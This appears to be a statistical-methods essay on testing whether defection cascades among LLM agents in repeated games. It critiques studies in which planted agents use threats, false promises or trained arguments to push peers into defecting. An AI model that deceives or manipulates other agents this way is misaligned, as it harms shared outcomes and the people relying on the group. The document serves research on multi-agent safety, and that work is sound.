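A researcher might say that cooperation has collapsed once fewer than half of the ordinary agents cooperate. In a group of four with three ordinary agents, that means at least two of the three defect in the same round. If each defects independently in 20% of moves, this happens by chance in about 10% of rounds, and 67% of groups have at least one such round in ten. Requiring two such rounds in a row reduces these false alarms to 9% of groups.

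Collapse has a natural definition in some games because the agents share a resource that can run out. In the common-pool game that Willis and colleagues describe, one round in which every agent defects destroys the resource permanently. This makes the round of collapse easy to identify, but the rules prevent any recovery, so a lasting collapse is not evidence that the agents would have kept defecting.

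*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested how one uncooperative agent affects a group of four sharing a resource, such as fish in a lake. The agents negotiated and then each took some of the resource, for up to 12 rounds. The uncooperative agent followed one of six strategies, such as open greed, threats or false promises. A second language model planned that agent's moves and messages in advance and revised the plan after every round.

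The table shows how long the resource lasted and how often agents took more than a sustainable amount. The second figure in each cell is an average over all six strategies.

| Model | Rounds survived, without → with the planted agent | Unsustainable decisions, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 → 6.0 | 0% → 17% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 → 5.2 | 0% → 34% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 → 3.5 | 8% → 63% |
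| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 → 2.0 | 34% → 77% |
| Mistral Large | 6.7 → 4.6 | 24% → 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.0 → 1.0 | 43% → 80% |

Only the two GPT models sustained the resource for all 12 rounds, although the paper's summary describes cooperative groups as perfectly stable. Groups of Mistral 7B exhausted it in the first round even without a planted agent, so adding one could not shorten their survival time.

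The planted agent's own consumption depletes the resource, so a faster collapse doesn't show that the ordinary agents changed. In one plan that Kulshreshtha and colleagues print, the greedy agent takes 25 units a round and expects to have emptied the lake by round 7, which doesn't require any other agent to imitate it.

The share of unsustainable decisions is a little more informative. The planted agent makes a quarter of all decisions and can raise this share to 25% by itself, so GPT-5-mini's 17% is not evidence of spread. For Llama 3.1 405B, at least half of the ordinary agents' decisions must have been unsustainable, compared with 8% without the planted agent. Even this increase may overstate how much their behavior changed. If the sustainable amount shrinks with the stock, an agent that keeps taking its usual catch will count as overusing once the planted agent has depleted the lake.

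### Counting converted agents

The largest reported effect of a single planted defector comes from *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Two teams of five agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Each round, the members of each team speak in turn and then vote on whether their team cooperates. The researchers trained "seed" agents to argue for one side and placed them among unmodified agents.

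One cooperative seed raised cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2% among agents running on Qwen3-14B. Among agents running on Llama 3.1 8B, one defecting seed lowered it from 62% to 13%. The main text does not give the number of runs for the defecting seed. Elsewhere in the study, unmodified Llama teams cooperated in 62% of rounds, plus or minus 26 points over five runs, so the baseline is uncertain.

The outcome is the team's majority decision, which includes the seed's own vote. If the five members vote independently, a team that cooperates in 62% of rounds has members who each vote to cooperate about 56% of the time. Replacing one member with a seed that always votes to defect would lower the team's rate to about 42%, even if the seed influences nobody. This would explain 20 of the 49 points. The true share is probably smaller, because teammates who have just talked tend to vote alike, so a lone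 dissenting vote rarely decides the outcome.

Hsing and colleagues also trained a control seed on general reasoning problems. Adding one control seed raised cooperation among the Qwen agents from 25% to 41%, more than 40% of the cooperative seed's effect. Adding more control seeds did not raise cooperation further, whereas adding more cooperative seeds raised it to 95.6%. A study of defecting seeds needs the same control, since agents may respond to an unfamiliar teammate regardless of what it argues for.

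To test whether the seeds' arguments mattered, the researchers restricted them to a bare recommendation. Cooperation with one cooperative seed fell from 62% to 38%, which suggests that the arguments accounted for much of the seed's influence. With three restricted seeds, however, cooperation was 50%. Three seeds hold a majority of a team's five votes, so the team would have cooperated in every round if they had always voted to cooperate. Either the restricted seeds did not always vote that way, or the average includes an opposing team that defected.

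Votes that changed during the discussion come closer to a count of conversions:

| Seeds in the team | Votes changed to cooperation | Votes changed to defection | Net change per ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 28 | 8 |
| 2 | 49 | 19 | 10 |
| 3 | 39 | 9 | 15 |
| 4 | 37 | 0 | 37 |

The total number of votes won over falls as the number of seeds increases, but only because there are fewer ordinary agents left to persuade. If all four team types played the same number of games, the net change per ordinary agent grows from 8 to 37. The table has no row for teams without a seed, so it's unclear how many votes would have changed without any seeds.

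Group averages also don't show who defected in the experiment by Seyedin and colleagues. Besides the games described earlier, they mixed five models in groups that could exchange messages but had no manager to punish anyone. They conclude that peers can contain one defector but not two. By defectors they mean Qwen and Grok, which rarely or never contributed in single-model groups without messages.

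With messages, though, Grok cooperated in 95% of moves when playing only with copies of itself, and Qwen in 62%. The middle column below averages these same-model rates over the members of each group, as a rough estimate of how often the group would cooperate if the models did not affect one another.

| Group of five | Average of the models' own rates | Cooperation in the mixed group |
|---|---|---|
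| Four Claude, one Qwen | 92% | 99.5% |
| All models except Qwen | 98% | 99.5% |
| All except Gemini | 91% | 90.0% |
| All except DeepSeek | 90% | 86.5% |
| All except Grok | 91% | 85.5% |
| All except GPT-4o | 90% | 84.0% |
| All except Claude | 90% | 80.5% |

Four Claude agents seem to have kept Qwen cooperating, and this may be due more to Claude than to the number of defectors. The group without Grok also had only one defector, yet its cooperation fell to 85.5%, lower than in two of the groups with both defectors.

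It is also possible that no other agent was converted in any of these groups. Seyedin and colleagues ran each mix twice for 20 rounds, for 200 moves per mix. The group without Grok had 29 defections, fewer than the 40 moves Qwen made. The group without Claude had 39, fewer than the 80 moves Qwen and Grok made between them. Whenever Qwen and Grok played together, both models' contributions drifted towards zero by round 20, so their own defections may account for the whole decline.

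### A chain of conversions

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its *reproduction number*, the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows when this number is above 1. The equivalent for defection is the average number of agents each defector leads to defect.

The threshold of 1 conversion per defector can't show whether defection is spreading in a group of four. If a planted defector and its converts convert the whole group, four defectors have produced three conversions, an average of 0.75. The average stays below 1 in a group of any size that starts with one defector, because there is always one more defector than there are conversions.

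Counting only the agents that the planted defector converts avoids this problem, but it requires knowing who converted whom. An ordinary agent that defects in round 2 has seen only round 1, so it can only have reacted to the planted defector or to another agent's unprompted defection. By round 4, an agent may have seen two or three defectors, and the experimenter can't tell from the record of moves which of them influenced it.

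The Reed-Frost epidemic model shows what a chain of conversions would look like. Each new defector gets one chance to convert each agent that still cooperates. If each chance succeeds with probability 0.2, an agent facing one new defector keeps cooperating with probability 0.8, and an agent facing two at once does so with probability 0.8² = 0.64.

With one planted defector and three ordinary agents, the chance that nobody converts is 0.8³, or 51%. The whole group can convert in four ways:

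| Order of conversions | Probability |
|---|---|
| All three at once | 0.8% |
| Two, then one | 3.5% |
| One, then two | 1.5% |
| One at a time | 2.5% |
| Total | 8.2% |

On average, 0.81 agents convert per group. The planted defector converts 0.6 agents (three agents with a 0.2 chance each), and converted agents account for the other 0.21. So only about a quarter of the conversions are a cascade in the strict sense.

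This can be compared with groups in which agents defect independently at the same average rate, 27% each. In the last column, half of the groups are immune, and each agent in the other half defects independently with a probability of 54%. This might happen if some prompts or model versions are more susceptible than others.

| Agents converted | Chain | Independent | Half of the groups immune |
|---|---|---|---|
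| None | 51% | 39% | 55% |
| One | 25% | 43% | 17% |
| Two | 16% | 16% | 20% |
| Three | 8% | 2% | 8% |

A chain produces more groups with no conversions and more groups with many than independent defection does, because the first conversion makes further ones more likely. Out of ten groups, a chain would leave 5.1 untouched on average, compared with 3.9 if agents defect independently. Chance alone moves these counts by about 1.6 in either direction, so ten groups are too few to detect the difference.

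Counting the groups that convert completely is no more helpful. In experiments with ten groups, no group converts completely 42% of the time when there is a chain and 82% of the time when agents defect independently. Two or more complete conversions would be good evidence against independence, since they occur in only 2% of experiments without a chain. But they occur in only 20% of experiments with a chain, so a researcher who relied on this sign would usually miss the chain.

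Running more groups would rule out independence, but the immune-groups column would still look almost the same as the chain column. Researchers need the order of events to distinguish those two. In a chain, later conversions follow earlier ones by a round, whereas agents that all react to the planted defector can convert in the same round. This difference is harder to see when some agents react slowly.

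The model also assumes that each defector has only one chance to convert each agent. In a repeated game, however, a planted defector defects every round. If each defection had a fresh 20% chance of converting each ordinary agent, at least one would convert in 99.8% of ten-round games. Researchers who apply the model should therefore state whether the chance applies to one round or to an agent's entire exposure to a defector.

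### One defector or several

The Reed-Frost model treats exposures as independent. If each defector has a 20% chance of converting an agent, the agent's chance of converting is 36% when it faces two defectors and 49% when it faces three, so each additional defector raises the probability by less than the one before.

Some behaviour spreads only when an agent sees several others doing it. An agent may ignore a lone defector as an oddity but follow when two or three defect, because it now takes defection to be normal or expects the group to fail. If agents defect only after seeing two others do so, an experiment with one planted defector may find no spread, even though a second would have made cooperation collapse.

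Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026), in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*, measured this response directly, though for beliefs rather than defection. They told a small Qwen model that some number of its ten peers, from none to all, had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, and read off the model's probability of accepting it too. As the number of accepting peers increased, this probability stayed low at first, rose steeply and then levelled off, as one would expect from a threshold.

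The threshold depended heavily on the prompt. For a plausible claim, the probability of acceptance reached 50% with 3 expert peers or 9.4 unreliable ones. Agents with a credulous persona accepted the claim after a single peer had, and agents with a sceptical persona never accepted it. An estimated threshold is therefore specific to the combination of model and prompt.

The researchers then placed 30 such agents in a network and let them influence one another. When a claim was moderately plausible, identical conditions led most agents to believe it in some runs and few to believe it in others. Hardly any group ended up near the average of these runs. Groups with thresholds can therefore differ greatly even when the experimenter changes nothing.

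Beliefs also spread further when an agent's neighbours were connected to each other, reaching 67% of agents on average, compared with 43% in a nearly random network. An agent in a tightly knit cluster is more likely to hear the same claim from several neighbours. Experimenters can't vary this clustering in a group of four where every agent sees all the others.

Researchers sometimes report a threshold as the share of planted agents needed to tip a group. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) simulates how posts spread on a social network. It calls a cascade global if it reaches at least half of the agents, and looks for the smallest starting share that produces one. In a group of four, this share can only be 25%, 50% or 75%. Two planted defectors make up half of the group, so the cascade would count as global before either of the other agents had reacted.

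The tipping share also varies with the setting. Hsing and colleagues tested their cooperative seeds in two stories with the same payoffs, five runs each. In teams of five, one seed raised cooperation from 32% to 36% in a story about a trade war and from 38% to 80% in one about sharing computer chips. In teams of ten with one seed, cooperation reached 98% in the trade war story and 100% in the chip story.

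They contrast these results with a simulation in which 100 agents trade in pairs, and conclude that pairwise contact requires about 50% seeds. The evidence for that threshold is weaker. Over the whole simulation, trades between ordinary agents succeeded 34.8% of the time without seeds and 38.2% with 50% seeds. Late in the simulation, the rates were 17.9% without seeds and 55.3% with 50% seeds, but by then many agents had died, and the survivors may have been the better traders.

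The pattern in a public goods game from the same study looks more like independent exposures. The ordinary agents contributed an average of 58.5 with no seeds, 65.8 with one, 69.5 with two, 71.8 with three and 73.4 with four. The first seed added 7.3 and the fourth only 1.6. These averages exclude the seeds' own contributions, so the increases reflect how the ordinary agents reacted. But the seeds promoted cooperation, and agents may respond differently to additional defectors.

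To measure how agents respond to one, two or three defectors, researchers have to set the number themselves. If they plant only one and compare the moves made when one, two or three agents happened to be defecting, the response would look steeper than it is, because two or three defectors are most common in groups that were easily converted in the first place.

Planting different numbers of agents solves this but requires more groups. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) reports an experiment with zero, one or two "anchor" agents in groups of ten, using three models and four versions of the game. There were 36 runs for each number of anchors, but only three for each combination of model and version. Replaying saved histories with one, two or three defectors edited in takes less compute, but it shows only how a single agent responds, not how the group does.

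### After the defector has gone

If ordinary agents keep each other defecting, removing the original defector should make little difference. Hsing and colleagues tested this for cooperation by waiting until teams cooperated steadily, then replacing the cooperative seeds with unmodified agents. Cooperation fell from 92.6% to 64.3% in one-seed teams and from 100% to 82.5% in three-seed teams.

Both figures remain far above the 24.8% for teams that never had a seed. But the researchers removed seeds only from teams that had reached high cooperation, and some of those might have cooperated well without a seed, so the fairer comparison is with seedless teams that also reached high cooperation. After the seeds were removed, the agents could also see the latest result, which the seeds had helped to produce. Hsing and colleagues suggest starting a new game among agents that had met a seed.

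Banerjee and Moghaddas raised the share of agents that never gave up the belief, then gradually lowered it to zero. Once the whole group believed, it kept the belief even after the last permanent believer had gone. Measuring how many defectors it takes to start a cascade therefore doesn't show how many it takes to keep one going.

### Why epidemic curves fit badly

Researchers can also fit an epidemic model to the share of agents affected over time. In the SIR model, people are first susceptible, then infected, and finally recovered and immune, so every outbreak dies out. In the SIS model, they become susceptible again after recovering, and the infection can persist at a constant level.

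Durupinar (2026), in *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, tested both models on a simulated panic. A language model set the mood and outward expression of each of 24 agents as they left a building, and one agent started out panicked. Averaged over 20 runs, the share of alarmed agents rose from 5% to 47% within 20 seconds, then fell and settled at 22% as the agents gathered in a safe place.

The root-mean-square error against the observed share was 7.6 percentage points for the SIS curve and 12.8 for the SIR curve. Neither curve reproduced both the rise and the fall. Both models assume that the chances of catching and losing the alarm stay constant, whereas these agents moved from danger to safety. An announced last round poses a similar problem in cooperation games.

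The two fits also gave very different reproduction numbers. The median across runs was 1.4 with the SIS model, while matching the average curve with the SIR model required a value of 5.0. The average curve was a poor guide to single runs, which settled with anywhere from 0 to 76% of agents alarmed.

Durupinar also fitted a model in which alarm spreads disproportionately faster once many agents are alarmed. It fitted no better than the SIS model, so the data showed no sign of a threshold. This is weak evidence against a threshold, because averaging runs in which alarm surged at different times can smooth out a sharp rise.

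In a second experiment, Durupinar traced the spread through space by placing four panicked agents at one end of a long, narrow lane and 22 ordinary ones along the rest. Over 30 runs, agents further away tended to panic later. Of those within 12 metres, 97% panicked at some point, compared with 31% of those 24 to 36 metres away. Screams carried only 20 metres, so unless someone had moved closer, the four panicked agents could not have alarmed the more distant group directly. Either other agents passed the alarm on or the distant ones panicked unprompted. Running the same lane without the panicked group would show how many agents panic unprompted.

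### Reach beyond direct contacts

Experiments with people have separated participants in a similar way to test whether cooperation spreads beyond those who witness it. Fowler and Christakis (2010), in *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks*, reanalysed public goods games played in groups of four. Participants changed groups after each period and never met the same person twice, so someone who gave more after meeting a generous partner could not have been rewarding that partner.

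Fowler and Christakis reported that a person's contribution influenced others up to three steps away: the people in the same group, the people they met next, and the people those people met after that. They found this for both low and high contributions.

In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) recruited participants online and placed them, 24 at a time, in a network with fixed neighbours. They also planted players who always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. The planted players' neighbours responded to them, but Suri and Watts found no effect on those neighbours' own neighbours.

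The two results may conflict less than they appear to. Suppose each person passes on a fifth of any change. One extra token then leads to 0.2 extra tokens from each direct contact, 0.04 from each contact's contact and 0.008 one step further, which is very hard to detect in any individual. But in groups of four that always mix with strangers, the 3, 9 and 27 people at these distances together give about 1.2 extra tokens. In a fixed network, many of the contacts at the second and third steps are the same people, so the total is smaller. The designs also differ in what they can prove, because only Suri and Watts set the contributions of the people whose influence they measured.

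*Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) recreates the changing groups with 16 language-model agents at four tables. Contributions averaged 5.93 credits and changed little over five periods. Adding behavioural contagion to the simulation raised the average by 1.76 credits. But an average over all agents doesn't show whether agents influenced others they had never met, which is where the two human studies disagree.

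Four agents are enough to test whether defection cascades, provided they don't all see each other. The experimenter can arrange them in a line, with each agent playing a separate prisoner's dilemma against each neighbour, and plant a defector at one end. The third agent never meets the defector, so if it defects more than the third agent in control groups, the second agent must have passed the behaviour on. Only a strong effect will be visible. If each agent converts the next in 20% of cases, defection reaches the third agent in 4% of groups and the fourth in less than 1%. At 60%, the figures are 36% and 22%. Larger networks, such as the 256-agent ones used to study cheating, contain many more agents at each distance from the defector.

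## Testing for an effect with few independent groups

Two sets of groups will differ somewhat in how often their agents defect even if neither set has a planted defector. A statistical test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. That estimate depends on the number of independent observations, which is far smaller than the number of moves when agents react to each other.

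### Why each run counts once

Suppose one agent happens to defect in round 2 and the other three retaliate for the rest of the game. The record then contains dozens of defections that all trace back to one chance event. A longer game would add more retaliation but little information about how often such events happen, so the researcher needs to run more groups.

Treating all those moves as independent is *pseudoreplication*. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) gives the example of a student who simulates a million data packets in one run of a network and reports a tiny margin of error based on a million observations. Because the packets all come from the same run, the student has only one independent observation. Krishnamachari recommends summarising each run in one number and doing the statistics on those numbers.

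How much pseudoreplication exaggerates the evidence depends on the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the variation in behaviour that lies between groups. At 0, two moves from the same group are no more alike than two moves from different groups. At 1, all moves within a group are the same. If m is the number of moves per group and ρ the intraclass correlation, then dependence multiplies the variance of an average by the *design effect*:

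design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of moves by the design effect gives the number of independent moves that would be equally informative. Ten groups of four agents that play twenty rounds make 800 moves, 80 per group. If the correlation between moves in the same group is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 79 × 0.3 = 24.7, so the 800 moves are as informative as about 32 independent ones.

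| Intraclass correlation | Design effect | 800 decisions are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 447 |
| 0.05 | 5.0 | 162 |
| 0.1 | 8.9 | 90 |
| 0.3 | 24.7 | 32 |
| 1 | 80.0 | 10 |

At a correlation of 0.3, doubling the number of rounds raises the 32 only to 33, while doubling the number of groups raises it to 65.

A researcher who ignored this and compared five groups with five others would greatly underestimate how much the groups differ by chance. At a correlation of 0.3, the usual test would be significant at the 5% level in about 69% of experiments in which the planted defector had no effect.

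The error is worst when a whole group receives the same treatment, as MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) point out for economic data in *Cluster-Robust Inference*. A planted defector is such a treatment because every ordinary agent in the group meets it. The error is smaller for comparisons within a run, such as between an agent's moves after a scripted partner randomly defects and its moves after the partner cooperates.

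Published simulations differ widely in how many runs they use. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) runs each condition three times, with three models interacting for 200 rounds in each run. It measures how similar the runs are by comparing all three possible pairs, but these comparisons are not independent because each run appears in two of them. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier work for relying on single runs. It repeats its simulation of an online forum 30 times and calculates its main confidence intervals from those runs.

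### A permutation test by hand

Once each run has been reduced to one number, an *exact permutation test* requires only counting. In the invented experiment below, eight groups play twenty rounds each. Every group has three ordinary agents and a fourth agent, which is a planted defector in all but the control groups. Each percentage is the defection rate of the three ordinary agents in one run. The researcher leaves the fourth agent out of the control groups' averages too, so that both conditions are measured in the same way.

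| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted defector | 30% | 40% | 45% | 55% | 42.5% |
| Control | 10% | 20% | 25% | 35% | 22.5% |

The difference is 20 percentage points. If the planted defector had no effect on any run, each group would have produced the same rate in either condition, and the random assignment alone would have decided which four rates ended up in the top row. The test goes through every assignment that could have happened:

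1. List all ways to choose four of the eight runs as the "planted" ones. There are 70.
2. Calculate the difference between the two averages for each of them.
3. Count the differences of at least 20 points in either direction.
4. Divide the count by 70.

The real assignment gives a difference of 20 points. Exchanging the 30% run and the 35% run puts the four highest rates in the top row and gives 22.5. Every other assignment that favours the top row gives less than 20. Swapping the two rows turns these two differences into −20 and −22.5, so four of the 70 assignments give a difference of at least 20 points in either direction, and the p value is 4/70 = 0.057.

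If the four highest rates had all come from the planted groups, the p value would have been 2/70 = 0.029. This is the smallest p value possible with four runs per condition, however large the effect.

| Runs per condition | Possible assignments | Smallest two-sided p value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 924 | 0.002 |

An experiment with three runs per condition therefore cannot reach the conventional 5% level in this test, however many agents or rounds each run has.

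The list of assignments has to match how the researcher assigned the groups. If the researcher paired the groups and flipped a coin to decide which member of each pair got the defector, the list should contain only swaps within pairs. With four pairs, there are 16 possible assignments and the smallest possible p value is 0.125. A p value below 0.05 requires at least six pairs.

With many runs, the list becomes too long. Twelve runs per condition allow 2.7 million assignments, and programs usually draw a random sample of them. If none of the sampled assignments matches the observed difference, some programs report a p value of zero. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) points out that a complete list could never give zero, because it includes the real assignment. The remedy is to count the real assignment as well:

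p = (b + 1) / (w + 1)

Here w is the number of sampled assignments and b is the number that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. If w is 9,999 and b is 0, p is 0.0001. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves that the formula is exact under certain conditions, among them that the sample contains no repeats and leaves out the real assignment. Small experiments can avoid the issue by listing every possible assignment instead of sampling.

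### Do copies of a model stay independent?

Researchers often create all their agents from one model and might hope that these identical agents start out as independent observations. *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents* tests how 30 rounds of conversation affect that independence.

The test, called SocCogEval, uses eight copies of Qwen3-122B with the same system prompt and settings. The agents sit on a committee that must divide a budget, either a $10 million community grant ("Greenfield") or $5 million for a firm's transition to AI ("Riverton"). In the main conditions, half of the agents get a private brief with one set of priorities, and the other half get one with different priorities. In the social condition, agents with the same brief then talk in pairs for 30 rounds, with six turns per conversation. In the solo condition, each agent writes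 about the problem by itself for 30 rounds and is told not to address or imagine anyone else. Both conditions use the same number of model calls.

Every agent answers a ten-item personality questionnaire, unrelated to budgets, before and after each run. For each agent, the researchers add up the absolute changes in the five trait scores, which gives a total between 0 and 20. They then average the eight agents' totals to get one number per run.

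| Condition | Runs per scenario | Change, Greenfield | Change, Riverton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefs, 30 rounds of conversation | 8 | 1.68 | 1.63 |
| Briefs, 30 rounds alone | 5 | 1.45 | 1.43 |
| Briefs only | 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| No briefs, 30 rounds of conversation | 5 | 2.41 | 1.36 |
| No briefs, no rounds | 3 | 1.19 | 0.98 |

Agents in the last row did nothing between the two questionnaires, yet their scores changed by about 1 point. The model's replies were partly random, and a sum of absolute changes counts every random fluctuation as change. The scores therefore mean little without a control.

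The main comparison is between runs with briefs alone and runs with both briefs and conversations. Adding conversations raised the change by 0.92 points in Greenfield and 0.91 in Riverton, or about 0.18 per trait on a five-point scale. The researchers applied the permutation test just described to this difference. There are 1,287 ways to choose which 5 of the 13 runs had no conversation. In Greenfield, every run with conversations changed more than every run without, so no other assignment gives a difference as large, and p = 1/1,287 = 0.0008.

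In Riverton, the lowest run with conversations ties with the highest run without, so swapping those two runs gives the same difference. Three other assignments give a difference at least as large in the opposite direction. Including the real assignment, five of the 1,287 possible assignments give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so p = 0.0039.

The effect also appeared when the researchers repeated the questionnaire with the randomness switched off. Agents that had no conversations gave exactly the same answers twice, so all the remaining change, 1.23 points in Greenfield and 1.09 in Riverton, came from the conversations and the agents' memories of them.

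The study's p values also depended heavily on whether the unit of analysis was the agent or the run. In a version without the agents' structured memory, the researchers compared three runs with three others. Treating each of the 48 agents as a separate observation gave a p value of 0.00000006 in Greenfield and 0.002 in Riverton. Treating each run as one observation gave 0.10 in both, the smallest value possible with three runs per group.

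The study's conclusion depends partly on counting agents, rather than runs, as the independent units. Its criteria for a positive result include a comparison with agents that had neither briefs nor conversations. In Riverton, this comparison passes with agents as the unit (p = 0.002), but p rises to 0.0545 with runs as the unit.

It is unclear how much of the effect is social. In Greenfield, agents that wrote alone for 30 rounds shifted 75% as much as agents that conversed, and in Riverton they shifted 78% as much. The remaining differences, 0.23 and 0.20 points, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14 and 0.39). Much of the apparent effect of interaction may come from having a long history in the prompt, whoever wrote it.

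The main outcome measure is also a questionnaire designed for people, and the researchers did not preregister that choice. They did not test whether the change lasts or affects behaviour, including whether it makes agents defect.

Other models gave mixed results. In separate tests with eight and five runs, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Seed-2.0-mini changed clearly more after conversations in both scenarios, and Llama 4 Scout did so in one. GPT-4.1-mini barely changed. GLM-4.7-Flash answered the questionnaire almost at random even without a conversation, so its results can't show whether conversations had an effect.

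The title's claim that interaction breaks independence goes further than these results. The experiment shows that conversations change the agents on average, but all agents could change by a similar amount and remain independent. Dependence means that agents in the same run resemble each other more than agents in different runs of the same condition, which is what the intraclass correlation measures:

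| Scenario | With conversations | Briefs only |
|---|---|---|
| Greenfield | −0.08 | 0.13 |
| Riverton | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The correlation was lower with conversations in both scenarios. With only five to eight runs per estimate, none of the four correlations is clearly different from zero. The design may also hide some dependence, because the two halves of each committee never talked to each other and could have diverged.

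The advice to count each run once is still sound. A low correlation on a personality questionnaire doesn't show that moves in a game are independent, since players react directly to each other's last move. Even a small correlation matters when each agent makes many moves. In the invented experiment with eight runs, the correlation is about 0.035, but with 60 moves per run the design effect is about 3.

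### Methods that use every move

Researchers who don't want to discard the individual moves can use methods that keep all of them and adjust for dependence. Applied to the invented experiment, these methods disagree considerably:

| Analysis | p value |
|---|---|
| All 480 moves treated as independent | 0.000002 |
| Cluster-robust errors, normal distribution | 0.003 |
| Mixed model, normal distribution | 0.007 |
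| Cluster-robust errors, t distribution | 0.022 |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 0.031 |
| Mixed model, t distribution | 0.035 |
| t test on the eight run averages | 0.035 |
| Cluster-robust errors, jackknife version | 0.040 |
| Exact permutation test | 0.057 |

Every row uses the same eight runs and the same 20-point difference. A researcher who tried all of these methods could pick the p value that suited the conclusion they wanted, so they have to choose the method before seeing the data.

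*Cluster-robust standard errors* allow for any pattern of dependence within a run and assume only that the runs are independent of each other. The program adds up each run's deviations from its condition's average and estimates the uncertainty from those totals. The method relies on having many runs. With few, the estimated errors tend to be too small, because the program calculates the averages from those same runs. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that such tests can then find effects "far more often than they should". Using the t distribution helps because it raises the threshold for significance when there are few runs. The jackknife version, which recalculates the result with each run left out in turn, usually gives the most reliable tests, though it can be too cautious.

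The *wild cluster bootstrap* builds artificial experiments in which the defector has no effect. It randomly keeps or reverses the sign of each run's deviation from the overall average, applying the same choice to the whole run. Eight runs allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs. In the invented experiment, 8 of these give a test result at least as extreme as the original result, so p = 8/256 = 0.031. MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the method as a routine check. It becomes unreliable when only one or two runs have a planted defector, and they note that randomisation tests, which include the permutation test, can work in some cases where it fails.

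A simpler kind of bootstrap draws whole runs at random, with replacement, and recalculates the difference each time. Krishnamachari warns that its intervals are too narrow with fewer than about eight runs. In SocCogEval, for example, the estimate of the effect of the briefs alone in Greenfield compares five runs with three. Its bootstrap interval is −0.83 to −0.05, which excludes zero, but the exact test gives p = 0.125.

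A *mixed model* assumes that each run has its own underlying defection rate and that these rates follow a bell curve, usually on the log-odds scale. It estimates both the width of that curve and the effect of the defector. With few runs, it tends to underestimate the width unless the researcher uses a corrected fitting method and a t distribution.

Thompson, Leyrat and colleagues (2022), in *Cluster randomised trials with a binary outcome*, compared several such methods on simulated medical trials with 8 to 30 groups and yes/no outcomes. They counted how often each method found an effect in trials that had none. At the 5% level, they accepted rates between 3.6% and 6.4%:

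| Method | Scenarios with too many false alarms | Scenarios with too few |
|---|---|---|
| t test on group summaries | 1% | 5% |
| Mixed model with corrections | 1% | 42% |
| Cluster-robust errors with corrections | 6% | 17% |

Too few false alarms are also a problem, because an overcautious test misses real effects. With eight groups of about ten people, the corrected mixed model found a non-existent effect only 0.8% of the time. In the hardest scenarios, up to 10% of mixed models failed to produce a result.

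The mixed model was most useful when groups differed greatly in size. When all groups had the same size, the simple t test detected real effects slightly more often. Runs of a repeated game normally all have the same number of moves, so researchers gain little from the mixed model. However, Thompson and colleagues simulated intraclass correlations of at most 0.1, and the correlation may be higher in groups of agents that set off long chains of retaliation.

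Corrections for few groups are easy to forget. *Increased risk of type I errors in cluster randomised trials* reviewed 100 published medical trials, of which 37 had fewer than 20 groups. Of the 100 trials, 67 used mixed models or a form of cluster-robust errors, and none of those 67 reported a small-sample correction.

*Bayesian partial pooling* fits a mixed model using explicit assumptions, called priors, about plausible values. It pulls each run's estimate towards the average of its condition. In the invented experiment, it would move the estimate for the run at 55% to roughly 51%, because part of that run's distance from the average is probably noise.

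Partial pooling always gives an estimate, even with three runs, but the uncertainty about the defector's effect depends on how much runs vary, and eight runs are too few to estimate that precisely. Their averages have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points within each condition, and the data are compatible with a true standard deviation anywhere from 7 to 23. The result therefore depends on the prior, and a prior that assumes nearly identical runs makes the interval too narrow, as pseudoreplication does. Researchers who use the method should show the result under several reasonable priors. The method works better when an experiment covers many models or settings, because it can then use all of them to estimate how much runs usually vary.

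For most small experiments, a t test or a permutation test on the run averages is enough. The t test also gives a confidence interval, here from 2 to 38 percentage points, which is more informative about the size of the effect than any of the p values.

Researchers can check their chosen method using only their control runs. They split these runs at random into two halves, pretend that one half had a planted defector, test for an effect, and repeat this many times. With a sound method, they should find an effect in about 5% of the splits. MacKinnon and colleagues describe such *placebo* tests on wage data, where methods that ignored the grouping produced far too many effects.

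### What a mixed model has to include

A mixed model protects against pseudoreplication only if it allows runs to differ in the respect being tested. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents*, the study of planted cooperators ("anchors") in groups of ten, shows what can go wrong when a model leaves out that variation.

The agents played a public goods game for ten rounds, and anchors contributed everything they had in every round. Without anchors, the share of their wealth that ordinary agents contributed fell by 3.1 percentage points per round. In the model, one anchor offset this decline by 2.9 points per round, almost stopping it, and two anchors offset it by 4.3 points, producing a slight rise. The researchers report p values below 0.001 for the decline and for the effect of one anchor.

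These results are about trends, but the paper defines only one random effect, a *random intercept* for each run. This lets one group start out more generous than another, but assumes that all groups in the same condition follow the same trend. If contributions collapse in one group after an early defection and stay high in another, the model treats the difference as independent noise in single moves. The model also needs a *random slope*, which gives each run its own trend. Agents within a run may also differ in their starting levels and trends.

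Leaving out random slopes can make the standard error far too small. Suppose single contributions vary by 20 points around their group's trend, and trends vary by 3 points per round between groups. If a researcher compares three runs with three others, a model without random slopes gives the difference in trends a standard error of about 0.6 points per round, when the correct figure is about 2.5. An effect of 2.9 points per round would then look like five standard errors when it is only slightly more than one.

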